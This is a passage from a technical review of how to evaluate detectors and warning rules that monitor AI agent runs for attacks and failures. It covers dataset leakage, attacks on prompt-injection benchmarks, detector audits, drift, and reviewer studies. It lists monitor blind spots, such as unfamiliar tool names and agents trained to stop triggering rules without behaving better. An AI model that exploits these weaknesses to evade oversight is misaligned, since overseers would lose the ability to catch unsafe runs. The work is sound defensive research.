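|---|---|---|
| The same task appears in training and test data | Score too high | Split by task |
| Run length stands in for failure | Score too high, but the rule may fail or reverse elsewhere | Split by agent, and compare with length alone |
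| A predicate contains the label | Score close to perfect | Cut runs before the unsafe act, and test each predicate alone |
| Artificial failures differ in style | Score too high | Learn from artificial failures, test on real ones |
| The analyst chose the threshold on test data | Recall too high or false-alarm rate too low | Split by date, and fix the threshold before the last period |

Runs of the same task often use the same tools, so a detector can recognise the task instead of the attack. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* tested detectors that used tool names, response lengths and a code number for the arguments. Their AUROC was 0.898 when a random split put runs of the same task in both training and test data, and 0.640 when every test task was new. The AUROC of detectors that read the full content fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891. Abbasi and colleagues found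 no clear drop on new tasks, probably because all tasks in each of their domains share one set of tools.

In the same attack data, all attacked runs came from one language model and the normal runs came from eight, so a detector could partly be recognising that model's habits. Splitting the data by agent is useful only if each agent has both normal and bad runs.

Run length is particularly unreliable. Failed SWE-agent runs were longer than successful ones, but Zhao and colleagues found that failed runs in SWE-Gym were shorter. There, a flexible curve fitted only to run size a quarter of the way through each run reached an AUROC of 0.794. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that the direction of the relationship can differ between task types within one benchmark. Longer transcripts predicted failure on τ-bench's airline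 tasks (AUROC 0.740) but not on its retail tasks (0.456).

Splitting the data won't reveal a predicate that contains the label, because the leak is in every part. Sometimes the label leaks through position alone. Zhao and colleagues describe a collection of agent configurations that list the tool the user needs first and the attacker's tools after it. A rule that flagged everything after the first tool found all 510 unnecessary permissions without a false alarm. In Naagarajan and Streif's comparison, always naming a failed run's last step as the decisive one was right 67% to 96% of the time. In their own data, only 66 of 596 failures contained a step that demonstrably made success impossible, and for the rest the label marks, by convention, the point where the agent gave up. An analyst who cuts runs just before a labelled step should check how people chose that step.

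Style can reveal the label too. In AgentDrift, a synthetic collection, the text "2026" appeared in 74.2% of the ordinary harmless training runs and 4.6% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the runs where an attack succeeded and in no harmless run. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift, where one reached an AUROC of 0.999. On AgentDojo, none of the five did better than chance (0.47 to 0.52). AlignmentCheck, which they hadn't trained on either collection, reached 0.930 on AgentDojo, but at a 2% attack rate its standard decision rule would have a precision of only 9.6%.

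Choosing a threshold on the test data can make the false-alarm rate look too low. If an analyst sets the threshold just above the highest score among 100 normal test runs, the false-alarm rate in that test is 0%. But as in conformal calibration, the next normal run has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring higher than all 100.

With ten unsafe runs, a split by date might leave two or three for testing, too few to measure recall. The same split gives a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, because hundreds of normal runs remain. To measure recall, the analyst can hold out one task or one group of linked runs at a time, so that every unsafe run is used for testing once.

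### An audit of behavioural detectors

A well-chosen split doesn't help if a predicate measures something other than its name suggests. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) audited the detectors in their evaluation software. Eight models solved arithmetic word problems with a calculator that returned a wrong value for 15% of calls. The software recorded the true value and the one the agent received. Detectors then labelled whether the final answer was correct, whether the agent had re-checked a result, and what had happened to each wrong value.

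One of the researchers reviewed 90 runs. The κ column gives agreement corrected for chance.

| Detector's question | Agreement with the reviewer | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Was the final answer correct? | 67 of 67 | 1.00 |
| Did the agent recover from a wrong value? | 19 of 19 | 1.00 |
| Did the wrong value matter to the answer? | 18 of 18 | not meaningful |
| Did the agent re-check the tool? | 67 of 81 | 0.29 |

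The perfect scores are probably too high, because the reviewer chose the runs and could see the automatic labels, and the team had used the same runs to improve the recovery detector. Two other people then labelled 40 random runs without seeing any labels. They agreed poorly with the re-checking detector (κ of 0.28 and −0.18) and little better with each other (0.29). Even people evidently find it hard to judge from a log whether an agent checked its work.

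Twelve of the reviewer's 14 disagreements arose because the detector counted any repeated calculation as a check, including repeats by an agent stuck in a loop. The detector also missed recoveries that involved no second call. For example, if the calculator returned 29 when the answer was 30, an agent might continue with 30. Depending on the model, agents silently corrected between 10% and 85% of the wrong values whose effect the software could determine.

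In the pilot runs of gpt-oss-20b, the detector couldn't determine what had happened to 12 of 17 wrong values, because neither the wrong value nor the right one reappeared in a form it recognised. After Adeniji and colleagues improved the detector, that number fell to 2 on the same runs. In a second task, on chemistry, a server fault returned some of gpt-oss-20b's tool calls as plain text. The model's accuracy was 52% when those runs were counted as failures and 97% on correctly served runs.

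Each rule's output should therefore show whether the rule applied, whether it fired, and whether the log was complete enough to tell. In the invented coding data, the backup rule flags 2 of 990 normal runs, a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. But the rule applies only when the agent deletes something, and if 200 normal runs contain a deletion, its false-alarm rate among those is 1%. The 1% rate is more useful for predicting false alarms if the agent's work changes. If a new prompt made the agent delete temporary files in every run, the overall rate could rise to 1%.

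### When the agent or its surroundings change

Giving the agent a new tool can make a rule raise false alarms or miss unsafe runs. If the operator gives the invented agent a new backup tool that the parser doesn't recognise, the condition "no backup before the delete" will be true even when the agent has used that tool to make a backup, so the rule will raise more false alarms. If the new tool is instead a deletion tool that the parser doesn't recognise, the rule may never fire.

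Abbasi and colleagues simulated new tools by hiding the names of familiar ones. The simple classifier flagged 19.2% of harmless runs when no names were hidden and 65.7% when all were. For a small neural network, the rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. The rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% for a second version of the network, trained with some names hidden at random. This suggests testing every rule on runs with unfamiliar tool names before any new tool arrives.

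Changes outside the agent can also affect detection. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced the language model that played the customer, the AUROC of a detector that compared transcripts fell from 0.805 to 0.547. New tasks can also change an agent's habits. Three of the models that Adeniji and colleagues tested repeated 41% to 70% of the calculations that had returned a wrong value in arithmetic tasks, but no model repeated any in chemistry tasks. An agent that developers have trained or prompted against known rules may also stop triggering them without behaving any better.

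The total number of alarms is a poor measure of whether the rules still catch unsafe runs. In the invented case with 2,000 runs a day, the two rules raise about 11.5 alarms a day, of which 10.1 are false. If the rules stopped catching unsafe runs, the total would fall only to 10.1, well within ordinary daily variation. The number of confirmed unsafe runs is more informative. The expected number is 1.4 a day, so four days without one would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The agent may also have become safer, so the operator would then need to read more unflagged runs to find out why the confirmed cases stopped.

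Operators can spot other changes without labels by tracking the share of tool calls that go to tools absent from the training data, the share of steps the parser can't read, and the share of runs to which each rule applies. Small shifts don't always mean something has changed. When Adeniji and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b twice on the same questions under identical conditions, the two runs matched on correctness only 92.1% of the time.

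After any change of model, tool or prompt, the operator should measure false alarms again on new normal runs. If only the number of alarms has shifted, a new threshold may be enough. But Abbasi and colleagues found that resetting thresholds on 200 unlabelled runs from a new domain didn't restore detection, and the neural network's recall fell to between 12% and 27%. The operator should relearn the rules when they stop applying to the agent's work, when false alarms stay above what reviewers can handle, or when random samples reveal failures that no rule covers. The operator should keep the old unsafe runs in the training data unless the agent can no longer do what they record.

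### Do readable rules help their readers?

No one appears to have run a user study of learned warning rules on agent logs. The closest evidence comes from studies of other ways to explain agent runs and studies of rules in other fields.

In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) asked ten technical and ten non-technical people to diagnose failed coding runs. Each person saw one failure as a raw log, one with an explanation from a general-purpose language model, and one with a structured report containing a diagram, a cause and suggested fixes.

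| | Raw log | Language model's explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: minutes to understand | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Technical: correct cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Non-technical: minutes to understand | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Non-technical: correct cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |

These are large gains, but the study is small and Joshi was testing his own system. The paper also gives inconsistent figures, attributing 43.8% of failures to planning in one place and 1 of 32 in another. All the runs had failed, so the study can't show whether a report would help a reviewer reject a false alarm. *XAgen* (2025) describes an even smaller study, in which eight people rated a tool for finding faults in multi-agent work.

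The three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people miss errors when they read lists of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made people more confident, especially when they were wrong, possibly in part because of its rows of green check marks. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight as spot-checking rather than full review.

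People seem to understand short rules. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), a study of models for loans and fraud, people correctly identified how a condition affected the prediction in 92% to 100% of answers across all four formats tested. Finance and risk staff most often preferred rules that state only the direction of each effect, while AI researchers most often preferred point scores. An operator should therefore test the format with the people who will review the alarms.

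When rules are in OR-of-AND form, a reader can look for the one rule that applies and ignore the rest, as *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) explains. But *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) warns that lists of more than about ten rules become daunting. Shortening each rule may not help, since *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) argues that simpler rules aren't necessarily easier to interpret. Experts found rules more acceptable when each condition pushed the prediction in the direction they expected, which is another reason to fix the direction of conditions before learning.

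Understanding a rule doesn't guarantee a better decision. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) covers predictions from business process logs, which resemble agent logs more than loan data does. People found rule-based explanations the most satisfying and the easiest to understand, but the rules didn't significantly change how often they agreed with the predictions or how confident they were. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review of user studies, reports that rule-based explanations often made people rely more on AI predictions, even incorrect ones.

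At a base rate of 1 failure in 1,000 runs, about seven of every eight flags from the invented rules are false alarms, so a persuasive rule could lead reviewers to confirm many of them. An operator could test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same mixture of real and false alarms and showing the rule to only one group. The operator could then compare how many real cases each group confirms, how many false alarms it rejects, and how long each group takes.
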